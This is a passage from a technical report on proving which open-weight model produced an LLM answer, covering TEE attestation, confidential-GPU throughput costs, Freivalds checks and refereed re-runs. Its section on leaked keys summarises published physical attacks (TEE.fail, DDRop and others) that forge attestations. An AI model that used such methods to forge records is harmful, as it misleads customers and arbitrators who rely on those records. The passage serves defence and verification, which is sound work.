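2. It reads the log, checks it against the published root of the day's records and uses the random number to select answers.
3. It runs a prefill pass over each selected answer, then computes the margins and compares any fingerprints.
4. It signs a short verdict with the two roots, the thresholds, the number of answers it checked and the number it flagged.

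Outsiders verify the attestation and the signature as they would for a signed answer. They see neither the weights nor the prompts.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest a TEE as one way to make their verification server trustworthy. The server doesn't have to be fast, so it could even run on CPUs, and its program can be short and change rarely. That makes the program much easier to review than a complete inference service. The machines that serve customers don't need a TEE, and one or two confidential machines might be enough to audit a large service.

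The measured program must include the thresholds, or the provider could set them so high that nothing fails. The program should also generate the honest runs used to set the thresholds. If the provider supplied those runs, it could make them with an 8-bit cache, and the checker would then accept an 8-bit cache as normal.

For the disputed answer of 1 September, the TEE would skip the random selection and check the record the customer names. It would publish the overall result and the margins of the disputed words, so an arbitrator could see whether a failed check came from one altered word or from differences throughout the answer.

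## Running large models inside trusted hardware

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the provider in the example has to split its 140 GB of weights across at least two H100s. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory and could hold the whole model, but Kimi K2, at 554 GB, would need at least four B200s. When GPUs split a model, they exchange intermediate results for every token. These results leave the chips, so a TEE has to protect them as well.

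### From the processor to the GPUs

The GPU can't read a confidential VM's encrypted memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how data instead passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can access. Software in the VM encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer. The provider can read the buffer too, but sees only encrypted data. The GPU fetches the data, checks and decrypts it, and writes it to a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way.

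GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection, and chips called NVSwitches route the traffic. The protection depends on the generation and the mode:

| Mode | GPUs in one confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | What the attestation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU (H100, H200, Blackwell) | One | Encrypted | None | The GPU |
| Protected PCIe (H100, H200) | All eight in the server, with four switches | Encrypted | Unencrypted | GPUs and switches |
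| Multi-GPU (B200, B300) | Up to eight | Encrypted | Encrypted | GPUs, but on the B300 not the software that sets up the switches |

When Nvidia announced Protected PCIe, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode relies instead on one VM owning every GPU and switch in the server. Someone who tapped the NVLink connections on the board could read the traffic, and perhaps alter it. In its stated goal of resisting basic physical attacks, Nvidia names the PCIe connection (the standard link between CPU and GPU) and the memory connection, but not NVLink.

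For the re-run on four H100s, Protected PCIe also requires the provider to assign a whole eight-GPU server to the VM and leave four of its GPUs idle, because Nvidia doesn't offer a confidential VM with four H100s.

### Fast arithmetic, slow transfers

In May 2026, Yin and Wang (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows an Nvidia B300 in *The Serialized Bridge*. Large matrix multiplications ran at 0.998 times normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 0.1% longer than usual. But when the GPU served LLMs through vLLM with many simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 13–27%. It fell less for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, than for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.

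The loss came from transfers between the VM and the GPU. Bandwidth from the VM to the GPU dropped from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. An inference program normally continues with other work during a copy, but in confidential mode it had to wait until the copy finished. Copies also stopped running in parallel. With sixteen streams of tiny copies from the GPU, each copy took 39 microseconds, compared with 40 for a single stream. Outside confidential mode, the extra streams reduced the time from 17 to 13 microseconds.

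To find out how this slows an answer, Yin and Wang profiled a Qwen model with 27 billion weights serving 128 requests at once. Throughput fell from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second. vLLM makes six small copies to the GPU at every decode step. Across 1,138 of these copies, the average time rose from 32 to 1,389 microseconds, which accounts for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost in the profile.

The delay per copy is less certain than the bottleneck. Yin and Wang infer a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds whenever data crosses to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who ran similar tests on the B200, found only 3 to 6 microseconds of encryption setup for a small transfer and about 12 extra microseconds for every command sent to the GPU. When Yin and Wang combined some copies or reused the copies' memory, they saved at most 1 of about 30 milliseconds per token. The copies were probably slow mainly because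 they were waiting for other transfers.

### What the fixes recover

By default, vLLM prepares the next decode step while it is still copying the last step's results from the GPU. This saves time only if transfers can overlap with other work. Yin and Wang turned this feature off with a single option, and throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. That closed 57% of the gap to the unprotected GPU, which reached 4,522 with the default setting. With the feature off in both cases, confidential mode was only about 1% slower.

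They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that lets a separate thread wait for the copy while the main program continues. With 512 simultaneous requests, throughput was 6,020 tokens per second without protection, 5,026 with protection, and 5,518 with protection and the patch. The patch recovered about half of the loss and brought throughput to 92% of normal. The measurements don't support the abstract's claim that the patch recovers up to 92% of the loss.

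The largest improvement was in loading the model. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B (about 63 GB in this version) into the confidential GPU. A faster general-purpose loader took 36 seconds. Yin and Wang then spread the copying over eight sessions with the GPU, because each session gets its own share of the protected transfer capacity. Loading then took 20 seconds, or 8.4 seconds if the program opened the sessions in advance and closed them in the background.

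All these loading tests ran in confidential mode, so the 34-fold improvement doesn't show how much that mode slows loading. Much of the improvement would probably be available on an ordinary machine too. At the same rates, the 140 GB in the example would take over ten minutes to load with the default loader and about 19 seconds with the best one. The fastest time came from a warm run, and a first load from disk that also checks the hash tree would probably take longer. Even ten minutes hardly matters for a single disputed answer, but it matters more to a service that often restarts machines or switches between models.

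Yin and Wang work for Phala, whose gateway appeared in the Venice audit, and Phala has an interest in showing that confidential GPUs can be fast. Their headline B300 figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware they have since returned. They reproduced the benefit of the scheduling option on three kinds of workload, but they did not reproduce the B300 result for the patch. The fivefold drop in bandwidth is large enough to be convincing without repeated runs, especially since they found almost the same drop on an H200. But a difference of a few percentage points between two models could be chance.

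### Why other tests found smaller losses

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, report performance losses of 1–3% for well-configured services on B200s. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. These figures are compatible with a loss of 27%, because the tests used different software and workloads.

| Test | Hardware | Software and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
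| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Default vLLM, 26–35 billion weights | 13–28% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM without overlapping steps, 27 billion | 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Unmodified SGLang, 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Patched SGLang, 72 billion | Mostly about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Patched SGLang, 229 billion | About 3%, or 14% for short answers |
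| Nvidia | B300 server | Patched SGLang, 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | vLLM, 7 billion | 4–8% |

The worst loss in the first row was 27.6%, slightly above the headline range. The second row compares vLLM running in confidential mode without overlapping steps to the fastest unprotected setting.

Software makes the biggest difference to the slowdown. SGLang also overlaps its steps, and Asad and Grunseid traced the loss of 34–39% to the same problem that Yin and Wang found in vLLM. Their patch, much like Yin and Wang's, uses a separate worker for the copy. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* found a similar contrast on an H100. A straightforward PyTorch program ran 1.87 times slower in the TEE, but after tuning, models with more than 30 billion weights had only 1% more latency.

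The length of a decode step matters too. If a step normally takes t milliseconds and confidential mode adds d, the loss of throughput is

loss = d / (t + d)

In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests with unpatched vLLM and eight simultaneous requests, t was 4.51 and d was 2.28, for a loss of 34%. If d stayed the same and a larger batch or model raised t to 20, the loss would be 10%. A faster GPU increases the loss because it shortens t but not d. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300 with the same workload.

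Commands to the GPU also contribute to d. A program can record a sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and start the whole sequence with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the program sent every operation separately, but only 4% longer with a graph. Inference programs typically split the graph at every layer, so graphs reduce the slowdown less in practice.

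The loss can be hard to see when demand is low. Yin and Wang measured a loss of just 1.1% when requests arrived slowly enough that the B300 was often idle, but the provider still has less capacity at busy times.

Nvidia's "up to 98%" is close to a best case. Throughput fell by 2% or less in only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length in its table, and the average loss was 3.9%. Nvidia also lists time to first token among its measurements but gives no figures for it. A provider that uses patched software can expect to lose a few percent of its throughput, and one that switches on confidential mode with no other changes could lose a third.

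### Running the model on CPUs alone

A provider can avoid the transfers by running the model on the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and found that TDX reduced throughput by 5.5–10.7% on one processor and 12–24% on two. The reduction was larger on two because the connection between them needs encryption and the software for confidential VMs placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

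These percentages look similar to those for GPUs, but CPUs are much slower to begin with. Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, measured 3.4 tokens per second for a 14-billion-weight model in a confidential VM, compared with 69 on an unprotected GPU. Their comparison between protected and unprotected CPUs is less useful because the two set-ups were evidently not equivalent. The smallest model ran more than twice as fast with protection as without it.

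CPUs can still be economical for small jobs. For a 7-billion-weight model, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU when few requests arrived at once. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took more than 200 milliseconds per token on two processors. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than 100 seconds, which is too slow for a chat service but acceptable for resolving a dispute. The verifier would normally have to allow for small differences from the original GPU run.

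### The cost of encrypting NVLink

On several GPUs, the performance loss also depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. In tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model, the GPUs add up their partial results at every layer. Asad and Grunseid measured this operation on four B200s at 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it, a drop of 16%, although their table gives 10%. With encryption, small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

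The effect on a whole answer is usually smaller, because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data. Most of the loss comes from prefill, which transfers large amounts of data at every layer. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss in single runs was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. When the 2,048-token test was repeated in two sessions of five runs each, the loss was about 3%.

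Using fewer GPUs per model reduces the loss. Four B200s lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. Each GPU can also handle attention, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another, for its own share of the requests. A 397-billion-weight model divided this way lost 1.9% with prompts of 32,000 tokens, while a smaller model that split attention between GPUs lost 14.5%. The provider has to choose how to divide the model before it publishes its manifest.

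Confidential mode can change the rounding because it can change which kernels run. Asad and Grunseid report that it blocks a switch feature that sends the same data to several GPUs at once, so software that relies on it has to use a different kernel. Confidential mode also makes the GPU's usual timers unreliable, so inference programs that choose kernels by speed may choose differently in a TEE than on an ordinary machine. This is another reason to fix the choice of kernels in March.

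### The switches that nobody attests

On a B300 server, a program called Fabric Manager runs on the host, outside the confidential VM, and sets up the switches before the VM starts. It can divide the eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight, and each group can go to a different tenant (the party whose software runs in the VM).

According to Yin and Wang, a tenant can verify the CPU's and each GPU's report, confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode, and see from inside the VM how they are connected. The tenant can't verify which Fabric Manager program the host ran, how the provider configured it, or which routing tables it wrote into the switches. Those tables determine where the tenant's NVLink traffic can go.

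When eight B300s produce a signed answer, the verifier therefore has evidence about every chip that did the arithmetic, but must trust the provider about the connections between them, even if the provider is the party under suspicion. If the provider interrupted the traffic, the customer would get no answer. To change an answer from "no" to "yes", the provider would have to make a GPU accept false data as genuine. NVLink encryption should prevent this if it also detects altered messages. Asad and Grunseid say it does, but did not test this.

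Another advantage of having all eight GPUs is that the tenant shares no switches with other tenants. If a tenant has only two or four, a wrong routing table could send its traffic to another tenant's GPU, though encryption should keep that traffic unreadable.

In the H100's Protected PCIe mode, by contrast, the attestation covers the switches but the traffic between GPUs is unencrypted. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own attested VM and signing the routing tables. Until Nvidia or the cloud companies do something like this, a service that signs answers from several B300s should tell its customers that the attestation excludes the switches.

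The provider in the example can avoid the problem because its model fits on a single B200 or B300. If a customer distrusts an answer computed on several GPUs, a TEE with one GPU can repeat the computation, provided the verifier tolerates small differences between the results.

Yin and Wang tested only part of the multi-GPU mode they describe. Two B300s in one confidential VM exchanged data at 510 GB/s. Four GPUs started correctly but ran no computation, and a software fault on the host prevented a test with eight. The evidence that eight GPUs can serve a model in confidential mode comes from Asad and Grunseid's work with B200s.

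### Several servers and other chips

Eight B200s have almost 1.5 TB of usable memory, enough for Kimi K2 with plenty left over. The limit of eight GPUs per VM therefore mainly affects the very largest models, and services that use separate machines for prefill and decode.

Services that spread a model over several servers normally let a network card read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 GB/s for this route on H100s, compared with 40 GB/s on ordinary machines. The network traffic also needs its own encryption. Neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid measured a model spread over several servers. Such a service would also need an attestation from every server and evidence that these particular servers worked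 together on the answer.

A newer connection standard, TDISP, would let the GPU exchange data directly with the confidential VM's memory, removing the bounce buffers. The CPU, GPU, firmware and driver must all support it. Yin and Wang write that standard software doesn't yet support it, and Asad and Grunseid write that their own system doesn't either.

According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Vera Rubin NVL72 will protect a whole rack by combining 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia announced the system at the CES 2026 trade show and calls it the first of its kind. It could remove the eight-GPU limit. Nvidia claims it runs at nearly normal speed, but the independent tests above used only older chips.

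Much less is known about accelerators from other companies. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's accelerator TEE as the only one coming into large-scale use. Gu and colleagues cite research designs for two other kinds of AI chip, IPUs and NPUs, whose hardware is generally easier to modify. A provider that serves its model on chips without a TEE can't offer signed answers from them, but it can have a confidential Nvidia GPU re-run selected answers if the verifier accepts small differences.

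### Serving everything or re-running a share

To replace lost throughput, a provider needs more machines. If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction L, serving everything in TEEs requires

extra machines = L / (1 − L)

as a fraction of the original number. If the provider instead generates a share a of the answers a second time in a TEE, it needs an extra a / (1 − L). An exact comparison also requires reproducible answers from the ordinary service, which with Detent means roughly 4–17% more machines.

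For a service with 100 servers that re-runs 1% of its answers, the totals are:

| Arrangement | Extra servers |
|---|---|
| All answers in TEEs, tuned software (L = 3%) | 3 |
| All answers in TEEs, default vLLM on B300s (L = 13–28%) | 15–38 |
| 1% re-run in TEEs, small differences allowed | 1–1.4 |
| 1% re-run in TEEs, exact match required | 5–18 |

The figures come from different GPUs and models, so they only show rough proportions. Checking finished answers by prefill would reduce the third row further. NVLink encryption slows inference the most during prefill on several GPUs, but even a 15% loss has little effect when it applies to only 1% of the traffic.

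Re-running a small share of answers takes the least extra compute if the verifier accepts small differences between runs. With tuned software, however, signing every answer in a TEE requires only about two more servers per hundred, and each customer receives proof without asking for a check. Requiring re-runs to match exactly could take more compute than serving everything in TEEs, because it slows down every answer.

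A provider whose GPUs, such as A100s, lack a confidential mode would have to replace them all before it could sign every answer, but it could rent one confidential server to check a sample. A small provider whose GPUs have this mode doesn't need a separate machine for checks. Gu and colleagues note that a change to confidential mode takes effect when the GPU is reset, so the provider could switch one of its own servers to that mode during a quiet period, run the checks and switch it back.

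## What follows if an attestation key leaks

A signed answer is only as trustworthy as the hardware key behind it, and chipmakers never promised to protect that key from the machine's owner. They designed TEEs for customers who rent a machine in someone else's data centre and distrust its software. In its review of Intel TDX 1.5, Google lists the adversaries as the hypervisor, operating system, start-up firmware and other software on the host. In the running example, the suspect is the provider, who may own the server and can open it at any time.

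Memory encryption covers some physical attacks, such as reading data from removed memory chips. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD exclude active tampering from their threat models, including devices placed between the processor and its memory while the machine runs. An attestation doesn't show where the machine is, so a verifier can't tell whether anyone could have tampered with it. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company with nothing to gain from an attack, but it is a serious gap when the TEE is supposed to stop its own operator from cheating.

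### Keys from fully updated machines

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks that use a small device attached to a server's memory, and a fourth followed in September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory. SGX (Software Guard Extensions) is an older Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole VMs.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | Result |
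|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key extracted |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under $50 | Protected memory read and changed |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and other signing keys extracted |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Attestation forged on TDX |

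All four attacks need physical access but little time. Schneier says TEE.fail takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives a figure of about 15 minutes.

In *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report extracting attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", meaning no security update was missing. SGX and TDX depend on the same Intel program for attestation, so one key could sign reports for either. The team then ran GPU work without any TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They didn't need a key from the GPU because they presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. Normally the start-up code in the confidential VM checks that the GPU is attached, but a forged CPU report can falsely show that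 this code ran.

The team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on AMD's newest server processors. They do not claim to have obtained AMD's attestation key, but a provider might not need it to forge answers. If the provider copied the key that the TEE's software uses to sign answers, it could sign false answers that trace back to a genuine attestation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that forges an attestation report without stealing a key. The researchers started a VM of their choice on a genuine Intel processor and made the processor sign a report with the measurement of a different, trusted VM. The attacker has to visit the machine once to install a device and can do the rest in software. The forgery also works in TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity protection, which Intel had recommended as additional protection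 against attacks like Battering RAM. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's processors is more limited.

### The makers' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 publication in which it had already stated the limits of this kind of memory encryption. It did not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models.

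AMD has made an exception before, for a different attack that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for that attack, so new firmware could evidently fix the flaw. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to update its memory encryption through microcode, so existing Intel servers will probably stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

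New hardware hasn't closed the gap yet. In November 2026 AMD announced chips that refuse to start if they detect physical tampering, but TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that these are specialised chips for uses such as defence and industrial systems. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. The threat model for AMD's server processors hasn't changed.

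### False records that pass every check

Suppose the provider extracts the attestation key from one of its own servers. It can then sign a report stating that a TEE started the promised software with the root hash of 1 March. It puts its own public key in the report and signs whatever answers it likes with the matching private key. The customer's nonce doesn't help, since the provider can sign a new report after receiving it. A verifier would find valid certificates, the expected measurements, the right root hash and a correct signature. The provider can produce any number of false records this way, and a verifier couldn't distinguish them from true ones using the records alone.

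A key leaked from any other machine can do the same damage if the verifier accepts every genuine Intel processor. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its key. The chance of at least one leak is then 99.995% among a million machines and 0.02% among 20 approved ones. The chance would be far higher for a server whose owner is dishonest, but a verifier should still accept particular machines rather than a whole product line. It can do so because Intel's certificate for an attestation key contains an identifier of the processor. A forger with a key from one machine can claim to have run any software, but can't pass the report off as coming from a different machine.

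A provider that regrets a genuine answer could also falsely claim that somebody stole its key and forged the record. The contract can rule out this excuse by making the provider responsible for everything signed with its listed machines' keys, since the provider is the party that can guard those machines.

### Records from before the leak

If the provider extracts a key on 10 November, it can sign a new record and backdate it to 1 September. The arbitrator then has reason to doubt every September record signed by that machine, including the true ones. The customer can protect a true record by entering its hash in a timestamped log on the day of the answer, as the provider did with the root hash in March. A record whose hash was logged on 1 September can't have been forged with a key extracted in November.

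This argument requires a date for the leak, and the thief may be the only person who knows it. Extracting the key doesn't change the machine's "UpToDate" status. If investigators can establish only that the key leaked between 20 August and 10 November, even the logged record of 1 September is doubtful. When the suspect owns the server, a cautious arbitrator has to assume the key could have leaked the day the server arrived. Logging therefore protects well against a later theft by an outsider, but much less against an owner who intended to cheat from the start.

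The date on which the manufacturer revokes the certificate cannot replace the date of the leak, because false records may come from the weeks or months between the two. A flaw called Fabricked shows how long such a gap can be, although it did not involve a leaked key. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could use the flaw to forge AMD attestation reports with software alone. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about it in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. AMD has released firmware updates, so a verifier can require the new firmware for future answers, but answers signed on the old firmware remain doubtful.

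### Losing secrecy and losing integrity

The weights in the example are public, so the provider loses nothing if somebody reads them from a TEE's memory. The customer needs only the integrity of the computation and the report. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) concerns an attack on secrecy, in which a malicious host infers data from a confidential VM by observing effects such as cache timing. The attack could expose a customer's prompts, but it wouldn't change the model's answer.

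The integrity of attestation depends on keeping the attestation key secret. The TEE.fail attack only reads memory, but that memory contains the key, which lets an attacker forge attestations. A user can therefore still verify an open-weight model's outputs if other secrets leak, as long as the keys for attestation and for signing answers stay secret.

The distinction also determines whether it helps to involve more operators. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that integrity improves when several operators run the same work, because one honest operator is enough to expose a discrepancy. Secrecy gets worse, because each operator with a copy of the secret is another place where it can leak. If each of N operators is dishonest with an independent chance p, then

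chance that nobody exposes a false answer = pᴺ

chance that a secret leaks = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of three operators independently has a 10% chance of leaking its key, the chance that all three keys leak is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one leaks is 27%. A provider with an open-weight model can therefore benefit from having several operators check its outputs, while one with secret weights has to weigh each additional check against the risk of leaking those weights.

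### Revoking the key

A verifier can reject a key once it learns that the key has leaked. Intel is also developing signed statements of ownership for individual machines. A factory reset would give a machine a new identity and invalidate the statements about the old one. This would restore trust in a machine that was briefly in the wrong hands and has since returned to an honest owner.

Revocation does little against a dishonest owner, who has no reason to report the leak and could extract the new key after a reset. DDRop involves no stolen key to revoke. Revocation also harms honest customers, because it casts doubt on every true but unlogged record from the machine.

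### Showing where the machine stands

A provider that rents its servers can prove that they are in the data centre of a company with no stake in the answer. Until recently this was difficult even on Google's cloud because, as the engineer at Ritual notes, anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and obtain an attestation that looked just like one from a Google data centre. Google has since opened a public registry of its confidential machines. According to Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, the verifier takes the processor's identifier from the certificate and looks it up in the registry.

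Intel's ownership statements would let any hosting company offer such a check. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format, which was still a draft in July 2026. Rezabek and colleagues propose a closer link that ties the CPU's report to a second signature from a separate security chip, which the cloud company has certified. This prevents a provider from combining reports from different machines.

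The customer must apply the check to the machine that signed the answer. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack that redirects a customer from the machine they verified to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. If the answer is signed, the verifier can look up the identifier in the attestation that contains the signing key.

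All of these methods move trust to the data centre's owner. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from a physical attack. The argument is plausible if the company only rents out the machine, but it fails if the company also runs the model in dispute, as Google does with its own models.

A proof of location is also only as reliable as the site's physical security. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, so an intruder would need accomplices and would probably leave traces. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways around such protection, including rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. If somebody takes a key from a machine in Google's data centre, reports forged with it will still pass the registry check.

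Location matters most for the second form of the scheme, in which a TEE re-runs selected answers. One or two confidential machines may be enough for that, and the provider can rent them at a neutral site. Putting the checker on the provider's own premises, as suggested earlier, gives the provider the physical access that all these attacks need. An alliance that is also called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm that a particular company controls particular hardware. The engineer at Ritual objects that this doesn't scale. That is true for a whole cloud, but even a slow procedure is practical for one or two servers.

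Blockchain projects that relied on TEEs have drawn a similar conclusion. According to the same survey, every network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than a valid attestation for admission or added such a requirement afterwards.

### Hardware from two makers

A customer could require two signatures on the same answer, one from a machine with an Intel processor and the other from one with an AMD processor. A forger who exploited Fabricked could then have faked only the AMD signature. This restores protection when only one maker has a design flaw or a leak.

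Requiring attestations from two makers' processors adds little if the provider owns both machines, because TEE.fail extracted signing keys from both makers' processors with the same inexpensive equipment. The two machines should therefore be in different companies' data centres. Nvidia doesn't count as the second maker, because its GPU's attestation report covers the firmware and settings but not the LLM's output. This is why TEE.fail could pass Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU.

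### Re-runs by independent parties

For an open-weight model, re-execution can restore integrity without relying on any hardware key, because a forger who has the leaked key still can't change what the public weights compute. In the example, three organisations that the customer and the provider both accept could download the weights, check the root hash and run the recorded prompt on their own H100s. If the signed record contains "yes" and all three find that the committed model would have answered "no" by a clear margin, the record is false even if its signature is valid.

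The input still has to be genuine, because a provider with a leaked key could forge a record whose input contains a hidden instruction to answer "yes". The customer should therefore log a hash of the original record before any dispute. Unlike a logged attestation, the hash remains useful no matter when the key leaked, because it fixes the input and the answer even if the signature on them proves nothing.

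A provider that signs every answer should also keep everything needed to re-run the model. If it keeps only signatures, a key leak would leave the customer and the arbitrator with no independent way to check a disputed answer. Keeping re-runs possible takes some storage and careful control of software versions.

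## Checking with less trusted hardware, or none

Because hardware keys can leak, a customer may prefer a check that relies on less hardware, or on none. Most such checks need either much more computation or a verifier who has the weights.

### A processor that checks the GPU

Running an LLM consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose an untrusted GPU returns C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

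A(Br) = Cr

Freivalds published this test in 1977. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (3, 10), Br is (75, 101) and A(Br) is (277, 629). Cr is (277, 639), so the checker rejects the product. If the checker picks each entry of r at random from q whole numbers, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/q, which is about one in four billion for 32-bit entries.

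Multiplying 1,000 rows of activations by an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix takes 67 billion multiplications. The test takes about 84 million, 800 times fewer, and most go into multiplying the weights by r. A checker that keeps r secret can do that part once and reuse the result. Reuse matters most in decode, where a request adds only one row at a time. Computing that row takes 67 million multiplications. A test with a new r takes slightly more, but one that reuses the earlier result takes only 16,384.

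If the GPU's owner learned r, they could choose errors that cancel. In the small example, both entries in the second row (53, 47) are wrong, but the row also gives 629 and passes. The checker can keep r secret by running in a TEE on the CPU.

*Slalom* (2018) used this division of labour for image-recognition networks. The GPU multiplied the matrices, and the TEE tested the products and did the remaining steps. This was 6 to 20 times faster than running the whole network in the TEE. It worked well because the remaining steps were simple, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

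LLMs are harder because of attention. For one attention head, and leaving out the mask that hides later tokens, the model computes

S = QKᵀ/√d, E = exp(S), Z = E·1, U = EV, output = U/Z

Q, K and V hold d numbers for each token, and 1 is a column of ones. For a 6,000-token prompt, S has 36 million entries per head in every layer. Under Slalom's approach, the GPU would send all of them to the TEE, which would compute the exponentials and send them back.

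*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that leaves the whole calculation on the GPU. It checks the matrix products and the exponentials separately, with both checks designed for floating-point numbers, where even correctly computed results contain rounding errors. In long conversations, the stored K and V may no longer fit in GPU memory, so the TEE does part of the decode work itself. A CPU is at less of a disadvantage for this work because decode attention depends mainly on memory speed. An Nvidia H20 has over 120 times the computing speed of a typical server CPU, but reads memory only about eight times as fast.

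Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion weights on an Intel TDX machine. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6–3.4 times as fast as Slalom's approach and 3.1–5.2 times as fast as a TEE without a GPU. For outputs of 10,000 tokens, it was 3.9–5.4 times as fast as Slalom's approach and 2.2–3.2 times as fast as the TEE alone, so Slalom's approach was slower than not using a GPU.

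Both comparisons are with slow alternatives. A provider with confidential GPUs and tuned software loses only a few percent of its throughput, so VeriAttn mainly suits owners of older or cheaper GPUs without a confidential mode. With VeriAttn, the customer no longer has to trust Nvidia but still relies on the CPU's attestation key, which TEE.fail extracted. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory could also look for the secret r. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that leaks of such secrets can undermine integrity.

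### Several runs and a referee

Without any trusted chip, several parties can run the same model on the same input and let a referee settle disagreements. Arun and colleagues call this refereed delegation, and it is the basis of Verde, the protocol that needed Gensyn's reproducible arithmetic. In outline, a dispute between two parties goes like this:

1. Each party hashes the intermediate result of every step and sends the referee the root of a hash tree over these hashes.
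2. If the roots are equal, the referee accepts the answer.
3. Otherwise the referee asks both parties for the hash from halfway through the run. If the two hashes are equal, the runs first differ in the second half. If not, they first differ in the first half. The referee repeats this within the relevant half.
4. Eventually one step remains where both parties agree on the input but not on the output. The referee computes that step and sees who is wrong.

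If the parties hash every layer's result for every token, a 500-token answer from an 80-layer model has 40,000 steps, and the referee finds the disputed one in 16 rounds. The referee can then narrow the dispute to a single operation within that layer. Either party can supply the weights for that operation, with a path to the root hash of 1 March.

One honest party is enough, because its results will be correct at whichever step the referee recomputes. But the two runs must match bit for bit, or the referee would find a rounding difference instead of a false step. Someone also has to pay for at least two full runs. Arun and colleagues add that the parties must be unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, which could happen if they all rent from the same data centre.

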